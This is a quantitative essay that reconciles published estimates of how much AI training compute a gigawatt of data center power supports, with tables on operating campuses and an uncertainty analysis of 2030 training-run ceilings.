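Published estimates of how much training a gigawatt can support differ by almost a factor of five. They are hard to compare because they start from different amounts of power, and some count only IT power. Dividing each result by its gigawatts of facility power and scaling it to 100 days makes them comparable. The reference case is 4.4e27 FLOP per gigawatt of facility power over 100 days.

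In June 2024, Patel and Nishball calculated that 100,000 H100s could do about 6e26 FLOP in 100 days. The same year, Epoch AI estimated that a 5 GW campus could do about 7e28 FLOP in 100 days by 2030, or 2e29 in a run of more than 300 days. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated 5e28 FLOP in 100 days for 10 GW spread over 23 linked sites. All three estimates assume 8-bit training on every chip.

| | Reference case | Patel and Nishball, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
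|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated power | 1 GW facility | 150 MW IT | 5 GW facility | 10 GW facility |
| Hardware | GB200 racks | H100s | 2030 chips, 4× the H100's efficiency | GB200 racks |
| Server overhead × IT overhead | 1.74 | 2.14 | 1.96 | 1.68 |
| Peak PUE | 1.4 | 1.35 (added here) | 1.2 | 1.35 |
| Facility power per H100e | 1,160 W | 2,025 W | 425 W | 1,078 W |
| Peak FLOP/s per facility watt | 1.7e12 | 0.98e12 | 4.7e12 | 1.8e12 |
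| Utilization | 30% | 35% | about 35% (implied) | 30% |
| Published 100-day result | 4.4e27 | 6e26 | 7e28 | 5e28 |
| FLOP per GW in 100 days | 4.4e27 | 3.0e27 | 1.4e28 | 4.8e27 |

Patel and Nishball's 150 MW excludes cooling, so the table multiplies it by 1.35, the PUE that SemiAnalysis later used for a typical colocation site. Their article also puts the cluster's electricity use at 1.59 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 182 MW. That implies a PUE of 1.21 if the cluster ran at full load all year, and a higher one if it didn't. With a PUE of 1.21, the result would be 3.3e27 FLOP per gigawatt.

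### Why Epoch AI's two estimates differ threefold

Epoch AI's 2024 report does not state a utilization for its 5 GW campus, but its other inputs imply about 35%. The report uses 1,700 W per H100, so chips four times as efficient would need 425 W per H100e. Five gigawatts would then power 11.8 million H100e with a combined peak of 2.3e22 FLOP/s, or 2.0e29 FLOP over 100 days at full utilization. The published figure is 7e28 FLOP. Because that number is rounded, the implied utilization could be anywhere from 32% to 37%.

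The 2025 study lists 196,020 W of facility power per GB200 rack, so 10 GW supports about 51,000 racks, with a combined peak of 1.8e22 FLOP/s. At the study's 30% utilization, the racks do 4.8e28 FLOP in 100 days, which Epoch AI rounds to 5e28.

Per gigawatt, the 2024 report's estimate is 2.9 times the 2025 study's. Two differences account for the whole gap. The GB200 racks in the 2025 study need 2.54 times as much power per H100e as the 2030 chips assumed in the 2024 report, and the 2024 report used a utilization of 35% instead of 30%, which adds a factor of 1.16. The factor of 2.54 includes a difference in cooling, since the 2024 report used a PUE of 1.2 and the 2025 study used 1.35. Without that difference, the factor for chips and servers is 2.25.

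This agreement is partly guaranteed, because the 35% utilization was calculated backward from the published answer. But 35% is plausible, if optimistic, since Patel and Nishball reported that AI labs were reaching 8-bit MFUs as high as 35% on H100s. An implied utilization of 70% would have suggested a sparsity error or a different number format.

The two estimates use the same method but assume hardware of different ages. The 2025 estimate is deliberately based on existing racks, and Epoch AI expects a real 10 GW cluster to have better ones. With the chips and utilization from the 2024 report, the same 10 GW would perform 1.4e29 FLOP in 100 days.

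The fourfold efficiency gain looks achievable. With the reference overheads, Vera Rubin needs about 570 W per H100e, and another year of efficiency growth at 33–40% would reduce that to roughly 425 W. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 3.6 million H100e on 1,400 MW for a campus under construction near Abilene. If the 1,400 MW is IT power, as in Epoch AI's other site estimates, the campus would need 541 W of facility power per H100e at a peak PUE of 1.4, or 464 W at 1.2.

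Epoch AI's 2024 report also gives a wider range, 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP for campuses of 1 to 5 GW. At 1.4e28 FLOP per gigawatt in 100 days, a 1 GW campus would reach the low end in 71 days. A 5 GW campus would need 429 days to reach the high end, which is longer than the two to nine months the report assumes for a run. The high end therefore requires better chips or higher utilization than in the report's 5 GW example.

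### Completed training runs

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 4e25 FLOP over 72 days on a cluster that Epoch AI estimates at 27 MW. At that rate, a gigawatt would yield 2.1e27 FLOP in 100 days. This is about 30% below Patel and Nishball's figure for the same type of chip, mainly because Meta trained in 16-bit. Its GPUs averaged about 4e14 FLOP/s each, while Patel and Nishball's calculation assumes 6.9e14.

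EPRI's figures for Grok 3 give a similar result. A run of 4e26 FLOP on 150 MW for about 120 days is equivalent to 2.2e27 FLOP per gigawatt in 100 days. This is weaker evidence, because the compute and duration are outside estimates and the 150 MW may exclude cooling.

### Working backward from EPRI's forecast

EPRI's forecast for 2030 works backward from training compute to power. It divides growth in compute by growth in chip efficiency and run duration, holding utilization and data center overheads constant. Its central estimate for compute growth is 4.2x a year. If efficiency grows 52% a year and duration 20%, power grows 2.3x a year (4.2 ÷ 1.52 ÷ 1.20). If they grow only 33% and 10%, power grows 2.9x a year.

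EPRI combined these uncertainties by drawing many random sets of growth rates, with compute growth mostly between 3.6 and 4.9 times a year. The median growth in power was 2.6 times a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9.

The projection depends on the starting point as well as the growth rate. EPRI's summary gives a baseline of around 100 MW in early 2025, but five years of growth from 100 MW would give 5 to 21 GW. The published range of 4–16 GW matches the baseline of roughly 80 MW in EPRI's methodology appendix. That baseline comes from a trendline through many large runs, which EPRI considers more robust than using only the few largest. Starting from Grok 3's 150 MW would give 8 to 31 GW.

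At the median growth rate, the largest run would draw about 9.5 GW in 2030. If the run lasted 200 days and the campus matched the 1.4e28 FLOP per gigawatt in Epoch AI's 2024 report, the run would total 2.7e29 FLOP, close to the 2e29 that Epoch AI projected for 2030 in the same report by extending the trend in compute. With GB200 racks at 30% utilization, 9.5 GW would yield only 9e28 FLOP in 200 days, and a 2e29 FLOP run would need 21 GW. EPRI's 4–16 GW range therefore already accounts for several years of chip improvements, so an analyst who converts it to FLOP should use 2030 hardware.

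### Campuses operating in November 2026

Epoch AI's database has four operating sites with more than 600 MW of IT power. The table converts each site's power capacity into the training FLOP of a 100-day run on the whole campus at 30% overall utilization.

| Campus | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW of IT power | 100-day run | FLOP per GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 | 4.2e27 | 3.4e27 |
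| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,175 | 5.7e27 | 4.3e27 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 | 5.2e27 | 4.4e27 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,209 | 3.9e27 | 5.2e27 |

The last column uses Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.2 for Amazon and Microsoft and 1.4 for Colossus 2. For Abilene, it uses Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW of facility power for each of the eight buildings, or 1.18 GW in total. Fairwater Atlanta leads this column because of its lower assumed PUE, since Abilene has slightly more computing capacity per megawatt of IT power.

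Abilene's 5.2e27 FLOP is about ten times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, the largest known run. At the 17% utilization that DeepSeek achieved with V3, the total would be 3.0e27 FLOP.

New Carlisle has the most power of the four but ranks third in computing capacity because it uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives 300,000 H100e on 398 MW for the first seven buildings. At 1.3e15 FLOP/s per chip, this equals about 457,000 chips using 871 W of IT power each. A GB200 GPU needs 2.4 times as much power as a Trainium2 chip but is 3.8 times as fast.

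The newest buildings, 17 and 18, narrow the gap by adding 132,000 H100e on 127 MW, or about 1,040 per megawatt, compared with about 750 in the older buildings. Epoch AI projects nearly the same ratio for the next 14 buildings, which it expects to hold Trainium3 chips, so it has probably assumed Trainium3 for buildings 17 and 18 as well. The October 2026 opening date for buildings 17 and 18 is also an estimate, based on how long buildings usually take to start up after their roofs are finished. Without these two buildings, New Carlisle would have 686,000 H100e on 910 MW.

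### When agreement is not confirmation

Fairwater Atlanta's 1,209 H100e per megawatt matches the campus formula's result for GB200 racks, in which each GPU equals 2.53 H100e and needs about 2,090 W of IT power. This match is not independent evidence for the formula. Epoch AI usually lacks details of a site's hardware, so it infers the likely chip from the owner's purchases and divides the site's IT power by the IT power per chip, as the campus formula does. Dividing the resulting H100e by the IT power therefore only recovers the assumptions about the chip and its overheads, and the reference case uses the same overheads.

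One sign of this method is that the number of H100e per megawatt stays constant as a site grows. When half of Abilene was running, Epoch AI estimated 509,000 H100e on 412 MW, the same ratio as for the full site. New Carlisle's ratio also stayed between 752 and 754 as the site grew from 398 to 910 MW.

Company disclosures provide better checks. In October 2025, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, 9% more than the 457,000 implied by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which cites company disclosures among its sources, gives a total of 1,019,000 H100e. That equals about 403,000 GPUs at GB200 speed, close to the 400,000 in the announced plan. The agreement supports the site total but does not prove that every GPU is installed.

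*Largest AI Data Center*, a summary of Epoch AI's data, notes that the owner of Colossus 2 disclosed its chip types and counts. This makes the site's computing total more reliable than most. But when Epoch AI knows the number of chips, it can estimate IT power from that number by running the formula in reverse. The site's H100e per megawatt is an independent check on the overheads only if the power figure wasn't derived from the chip count.

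A site's total can also be wrong because it includes the wrong buildings or uses the wrong dates, even when the conversion from power to chips is right. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI removed several buildings from its estimate for Meta's Prometheus site in April 2026 because of information from an industry expert, and the projected capacity fell from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. Epoch AI also pushed back its dates for Abilene after a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was running there on April 22.

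Meta's GB200 site, described earlier, is a stronger test of the conversion because the company's engineers published both the GPU count and the power budget. Its 83,000 GPUs share 162 MW of IT power, which is about 1,290 H100e per megawatt at data-sheet speed. Meta's power cap slows each GPU by up to about 5%, which lowers the figure to roughly 1,230. That is within 2% of the formula's 1,209, although Meta reached it with tighter power budgets and slightly slower chips.

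## How much each assumption moves the 2030 ceiling

Raising utilization by 10% adds as much training compute as raising the power supply or the length of the run by 10%, because the campus formula only multiplies and divides. A factor's importance for a forecast therefore depends on how uncertain it is. Peak PUE will probably be between 1.1 and 1.4 at a new campus, so it can't move the result by much more than a quarter. A training run could plausibly last anywhere from 75 to 270 days, a range that changes the result by a factor of 3.6.

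With central values for every factor, a 1 GW campus in early 2030 would support a training run of about 1.3e28 FLOP, three times the reference case. The true figure could easily be three times higher or lower, mostly because of two decisions the developer makes.

### Low, central and high values

The ranges below are judgments based on the evidence for each factor. Each is meant as an 80% interval, with a 10% chance that the true value is below the range and a 10% chance that it is above. Epoch AI uses the same convention in its 2024 report. The last column shows how far the 1 GW result moves when one factor changes and the others stay at their central values.

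| Factor | Value giving less compute | Central value | Value giving more compute | High ÷ low | 1 GW run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak PUE | 1.4 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.3× | 1.2e28–1.5e28 |
| Server overhead × IT overhead | 1.75 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2× | 1.2e28–1.4e28 |
| Growth in chip efficiency, 2025–2030 | 26% a year | 33% a year | 40% a year | 1.7× | 1.0e28–1.7e28 |
| Overall utilization | 15% | 25% | 40% | 2.7× | 7.9e27–2.1e28 |
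| Duration | 75 days | 140 days | 270 days | 3.6× | 7.0e27–2.5e28 |
| Campus share | 25% | 50% | 100% | 4.0× | 6.6e27–2.6e28 |

In the central case, dividing 1 GW by both overheads (1.25 × 1.6) leaves 500 MW for the accelerators. A GPU in a GB200 rack does 4.2e12 8-bit FLOP/s per watt, and five years of 33% annual growth raises this to 1.7e13, for a campus peak of 8.7e21 FLOP/s. At 25% utilization, the sustained rate is 2.2e21 FLOP/s. Over 140 days, the full campus would do 2.6e28 FLOP and half the campus would do 1.3e28.

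The upper end of the overhead range is near the GB200's ratio of 1.74. H100 clusters had ratios of 2 or more, but operators are unlikely to fill a 2030 campus with them. Multiplying Vera Rubin's server overhead of 1.37 by the GB200's IT overhead of 1.14 gives 1.56.

The efficiency range leaves out EPRI's higher scenario of 52% a year, which would count the switch to 8-bit training twice and nearly double the result. The table also leaves out a further switch to 4-bit training, which could add up to about 50% on GB200-class chips.

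*Trends in AI Supercomputers* offers some statistical support for the range of 26–40%. Its estimate for complete installations, measured in 16-bit throughout, is 34% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 25–43%. Narrowing that to an 80% interval and compounding over five years gives a high-to-low ratio of 1.7, the same as in the table. The confidence interval only measures how well past data fit a trend, so it can't rule out a break in the trend.

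The low value looks cautious because Vera Rubin already does 1.8 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as the GB200. Chips would need to improve by only 17% a year from mid-2026 to reach it by early 2030, and by about 27% a year to reach the central value. The low value is more realistic for a campus that fills up over several years, since its average chip would be well behind the newest.

Older projections for 2030 are about half the central value here. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading system of June 2030 will do 2e22 16-bit FLOP/s on 9 GW, or about 4.4e21 8-bit FLOP/s per gigawatt if 8-bit is twice as fast. Epoch AI's 2024 report implies 4.7e21. But a gigawatt of Vera Rubin racks would already reach 3.8e21 with the central overheads, so these projections now imply a further improvement of 15–25% in three and a half years. They are probably too low for a campus with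 new chips.

The utilization range is wide because published results vary widely. DeepSeek-V3 reached 17% of its chips' 8-bit peak, and a run that spends half its time on reinforcement learning might average about the same. Reaching 40% would require about the 43% MFU that SemiAnalysis measured for a dense model on 2,304 H100s, along with 93% availability. The central value is below the reference case's 30%, which no published mixture-of-experts run has matched. Beam, at 7%, falls outside the range.

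The low value for duration is about the length of the Llama 3.1 405B run. The high value is nine months, the longest run that Epoch AI assumed for 2030. If a run would take much longer than that, a developer would do better to start it later. The central value is below EPRI's middle projection of 200 days but above the length of most known runs.

Campus share has the least direct evidence. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned AI supercomputers were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. This suggests a share of 10% before correcting for number format. The comparison uses each system's fastest format, but many of the runs used 16-bit, which may account for up to half of the gap. Correcting for this would bring the share closer to 20%. The fastest system and the largest run also didn't always belong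 to the same company. Still, the estimate is a reason to keep a low value of 25%, even though xAI used its whole cluster for Grok 3.

### Combining the ranges

The simplest way to combine the ranges is to multiply all the low values together and then all the high ones. For 1 GW this gives 1.3e27 to 1.3e29 FLOP, a spread of about 97×. That is far too wide for an 80% interval, because if the six factors are independent, the chance that all of them fall beyond their low ends is one in a million.

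A better method treats each factor as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits a quantity that is about as likely to be twice its central value as half of it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and for a sum of independent quantities, the squared widths add up:

(ln combined ratio)² = (ln ratio of factor 1)² + (ln ratio of factor 2)² + …

"Ratio" means a factor's high value divided by its low value. A factor's share of the variance is its squared term divided by the total, which measures how much of the overall uncertainty the factor causes.

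| Factor | ln of high ÷ low | Squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak PUE | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1% |
| Server overhead × IT overhead | 0.15 | 0.02 | less than 1% |
| Chip efficiency | 0.53 | 0.28 | 6% |
| Overall utilization | 0.98 | 0.96 | 20% |
| Duration | 1.28 | 1.64 | 34% |
| Campus share | 1.39 | 1.92 | 39% |
| Total | | 4.88 | 100% |

The square root of 4.88 is 2.21, and e^2.21 is about 9.1. The combined 80% interval therefore spans a factor of about 9 instead of 97, or a factor of three on either side of the central value.

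Squaring gives wide ranges much more weight than narrow ones in the combined range. If the operator published the exact peak PUE, the combined range would shrink only from 9.1× to 9.0×. If the developer announced that it would use the whole campus, the range would shrink to 5.6×.

The width also depends on the judgments in the first table, but not drastically. If an analyst accepted overheads up to 2.0, efficiency growth up to 52%, utilization of 20–50% and durations of 60–300 days, multiplying the extremes would give a spread of about 217×, and the lognormal method would give 12×.

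Comparing this range with others requires knowing which interval each source uses. Epoch AI's 2024 report gives 80% intervals, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which also combines randomly sampled inputs, gives 90% intervals. The same estimate that gives the 9× range here would give a 17× range as a 90% interval.

The calculation treats the campus's gigawatts as known. For a site whose power is estimated from satellite images, Epoch AI's error factor of 1.4 in either direction would widen the range from 9× to about 10×. Mistaking IT power for total facility power would also bias the result. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's disclosed computing capacity figures, such as 0.6 GW at the end of 2024, most likely refer to IT power. When a figure is IT power, PUE drops out of the formula and the central result rises by 25%.

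The lognormal method allows impossible values. With a median of 50% and a high value of 100%, it assigns a 10% chance to a campus share above 100%, so the top of the combined range is somewhat too high.

### Ceilings for 1, 5 and 10 GW

The developer chooses the run's duration and campus share, which together account for 73% of the variance. Cooling, servers and networks account for less than 2%, and chip progress accounts for 6%. Utilization accounts for the remaining 20%. Broken hardware and slow links lower it, and so does a developer's decision to train a mixture-of-experts model or spend more of the run on reinforcement learning.

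Estimates of the most a campus could do have a narrower range than estimates of what its owner will do, because the analyst can fix the developer's choices when estimating the maximum. The table shows the central estimate for each campus, with its 80% interval in brackets.

| What is fixed | 1 GW | 5 GW | 10 GW | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3e28 (4.3e27–4.0e28) | 6.6e28 (2.2e28–2.0e29) | 1.3e29 (4.3e28–4.0e29) | 9.1× |
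| Whole campus | 2.6e28 (1.1e28–6.2e28) | 1.3e29 (5.5e28–3.1e29) | 2.6e29 (1.1e29–6.2e29) | 5.6× |
| Whole campus, 100 days | 1.9e28 (1.1e28–3.3e28) | 9.4e28 (5.3e28–1.7e29) | 1.9e29 (1.1e29–3.3e29) | 3.2× |
| Whole campus, 200 days | 3.7e28 (2.1e28–6.7e28) | 1.9e29 (1.1e29–3.3e29) | 3.7e29 (2.1e29–6.7e29) | 3.2× |

The "whole campus" row is the ceiling in the ordinary sense, because it assumes the owner devotes the entire site to one run of uncertain length. If duration is fixed as well, utilization accounts for almost three-quarters of the remaining variance. Also fixing utilization at 25% would leave a range of only 1.8×, due to chips, servers and cooling.

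These ceilings are well above what current hardware allows. Epoch AI estimated that 10 GW of GB200 racks spread over many linked sites could perform 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days, roughly a quarter of the 1.9e29 in the table.

For campuses of 1 to 5 GW, the "whole campus" row runs from 1.1e28 to 3.1e29 FLOP, almost the same as the 1e28 to 3e29 in Epoch AI's 2024 report. Some of this agreement is luck, because the chips here are more efficient but utilization is lower, and the two differences partly cancel. The central values here give 228 W of facility power per H100e and 25% utilization, while the worked example behind Epoch AI's range has 425 W and about 35%.

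A 10 GW campus could plausibly run short of training data before it runs short of power, although Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint. Epoch AI estimated that the world's text, images, audio and video could support a training run of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP by 2030. The low end of that range is below the central ceiling for a 5 GW campus. Communication delays between chips would stop runs only at 3e30 FLOP or more, which is above every figure in the table.

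### How much power a 2e29 FLOP run needs

Epoch AI projected that the largest run of 2030 would use 2e29 FLOP if training compute kept growing about fourfold a year. Rearranging the campus formula gives the power for a run of that size:

facility power = training FLOP × server overhead × IT overhead × peak PUE ÷ (chip efficiency × overall utilization × seconds × campus share)

The next table uses the central overheads, 25% utilization and the whole campus.

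| Growth in chip efficiency | Gain over the GB200 | Power for a 100-day run | Power for a 200-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0× | 44 GW | 22 GW |
| 26% a year | 3.2× | 14.0 GW | 7.0 GW |
| 33% a year | 4.2× | 10.7 GW | 5.3 GW |
| 40% a year | 5.4× | 8.3 GW | 4.1 GW |
| 52% a year (counts the 8-bit switch twice) | 8.1× | 5.5 GW | 2.7 GW |

A 5 GW campus could finish the run in about 214 days if efficiency grows 33% a year. It would need 280 days at 26% growth and 165 days at 40%.

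Utilization matters even more. In the 200-day case with 33% growth, the required power falls from 5.3 GW to 3.3 GW at 40% utilization and rises to 8.9 GW at 15%. The central case also needs the equivalent of 23 million H100s, more than the 15 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide in January 2026, so buying the chips could be as hard as powering them.

Epoch AI estimated about 6 GW by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which drew 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to be 4 times as efficient, 8-bit training to double the speed, and runs to last 3 times as long. Those three changes together reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the result is 27 MW × 5,000 / 24, or 5.6 GW. For a run of 216 days, three times as long as Llama's 72, the central case here gives 4.9 GW.

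The same training run needs more power if it happens sooner, because earlier chips deliver fewer FLOP per watt. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers a national project that could power a centralized 7.4 GW run and, by the end of 2027, reach the scale expected for 2030. With three years of 33% annual efficiency growth instead of five, a 7.4 GW campus at 25% utilization would take about 255 days to deliver 2e29 FLOP. Two years later, the same campus could deliver it in about 144 days with new chips.

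### EPRI's simulation and its caveat

Independence is the weakest premise in these ranges. EPRI's forecast of power demand has the same weakness, which its paper discusses at length.

EPRI uses a Monte Carlo simulation that separately draws growth rates for training compute, chip efficiency and run duration, each from a lognormal distribution. The middle 80% of the results runs from 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, a high-to-low ratio of 1.32.

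Adding squared logarithms almost exactly reproduces EPRI's range for the annual growth factor, whose high end is 1.32 times its low end. If EPRI's three input ranges (3.6–4.9× for compute, 33–52% for efficiency and 10–20% for duration) are all 90% intervals, the formula gives an 80% range with a ratio of 1.31, and growth in compute causes about 79% of the variance. Over five years, the annual ratio of 1.32 compounds to a ratio of 4, which is why EPRI's forecast for 2030 runs from 4 to 16 GW.

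EPRI held utilization and overheads constant because it found too little evidence that they would change, so the 4–16 GW range leaves out the most uncertain technical factor in the campus calculation.

EPRI warns that its three inputs may not be independent. In the simulation, developers respond to slower growth in training duration by building bigger clusters, which raises power demand, but they might instead accept less compute. Similarly, developers may use efficiency gains for larger runs. In its summary of the work, Epoch AI describes the response to duration limits as the main reason power might grow faster than its historical trend.

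EPRI answers this in two ways. First, it gives a simpler forecast that extends the historical growth in power, 2.2 times a year, without separating it into parts. Second, it points out that training compute has grown about fourfold a year through many changes in the industry, possibly for technical reasons. A larger run needs more data and more preliminary experiments, so better chips alone might not speed up that growth much. The stability of past growth is a reasonable argument for treating compute growth as a separate input, but it can't show how developers would respond to a limit they have not yet met.

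### Dependence between the campus factors

A fixed campus avoids part of EPRI's problem because its power does not depend on what the developer wants, but several of its other factors still affect one another.

Faster arithmetic tends to lower utilization. In SemiAnalysis's tests, switching to 8-bit doubled the peak speed but made training only 1.6 times as fast. Epoch AI's calculation for the 2e29 FLOP run used the full factor of 2. With a factor of 1.6, the run would need 7.0 GW rather than 5.6 GW. Future chips could also have lower utilization if memory and networks keep improving more slowly than arithmetic.

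This kind of dependence narrows the combined range, since an unusually efficient chip would come with unusually low utilization. For two factors with correlation ρ, the sum of squares gains an extra term:

2 × ρ × (ln ratio of factor 1) × (ln ratio of factor 2)

A correlation of −0.5 between chip efficiency and utilization would narrow the six-factor range only from 9.1× to 8.1×, because efficiency contributes little uncertainty.

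Cluster size could matter much more. The ceilings for 5 and 10 GW are exactly 5 and 10 times the ceiling for 1 GW, which is right only if utilization does not fall as the campus grows. Epoch AI makes a similar simplification when it estimates how many GPUs a large run needs, and notes that its count is too low because utilization gets worse with scale.

Larger runs would have more frequent hardware failures, which could sharply reduce availability. If 2030 chips have the same TDP as Vera Rubin, a gigawatt would hold about 217,000 of them at the central overheads. At the lowest failure rate Meta has reported, a run on all of them would have a failure every 23 minutes. If each failure lost three minutes, using Meta's method of restarting only part of the cluster, availability would be 87%. On 5 GW, failures would come every 4.6 minutes and availability would drop to about 34%. On 10 GW, they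 would come every 2.3 minutes, before the previous recovery had finished.

To keep availability at 87% on a 10 GW campus, operators would have to cut the recovery time to 18 seconds or make the hardware ten times as reliable. Larger chips would help by reducing the number that can fail. If overall utilization fell from 25% on a 1 GW campus to 15% on a 10 GW campus, the larger site would do only 6 times as much training, and its central ceiling would be 1.6e29 FLOP instead of 2.6e29.

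Capping GPU power lets a campus run more chips but slows each one. An analyst who caps the reference campus's GPUs at 1,000 W but keeps the data-sheet speed would calculate a gain of 11% instead of about 5%.

Better chips may also change how long developers train. If a developer with a 5 GW campus stops training once it reaches 2e29 FLOP, chip efficiency changes the length of the run but not its total compute. Faster chip improvement also makes it slightly more attractive to wait before starting. Raising annual chip improvement from 26% to 40% shortens the best duration from about 274 to 254 days if algorithms improve threefold a year.

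The correlation between run duration and campus share has the largest effect on the range, and its sign is unclear. A company that gives a whole campus to one run has nowhere there to serve users or test ideas, so it may want to finish quickly. With a correlation of −0.5, the combined range would narrow from 9.1× to 5.8×. But a company that cares most about having the largest model might use the whole campus and train for as long as it can. A correlation of +0.5 would widen the range to 13×. Too few developers disclose both run duration and campus share to tell which pattern is more common.
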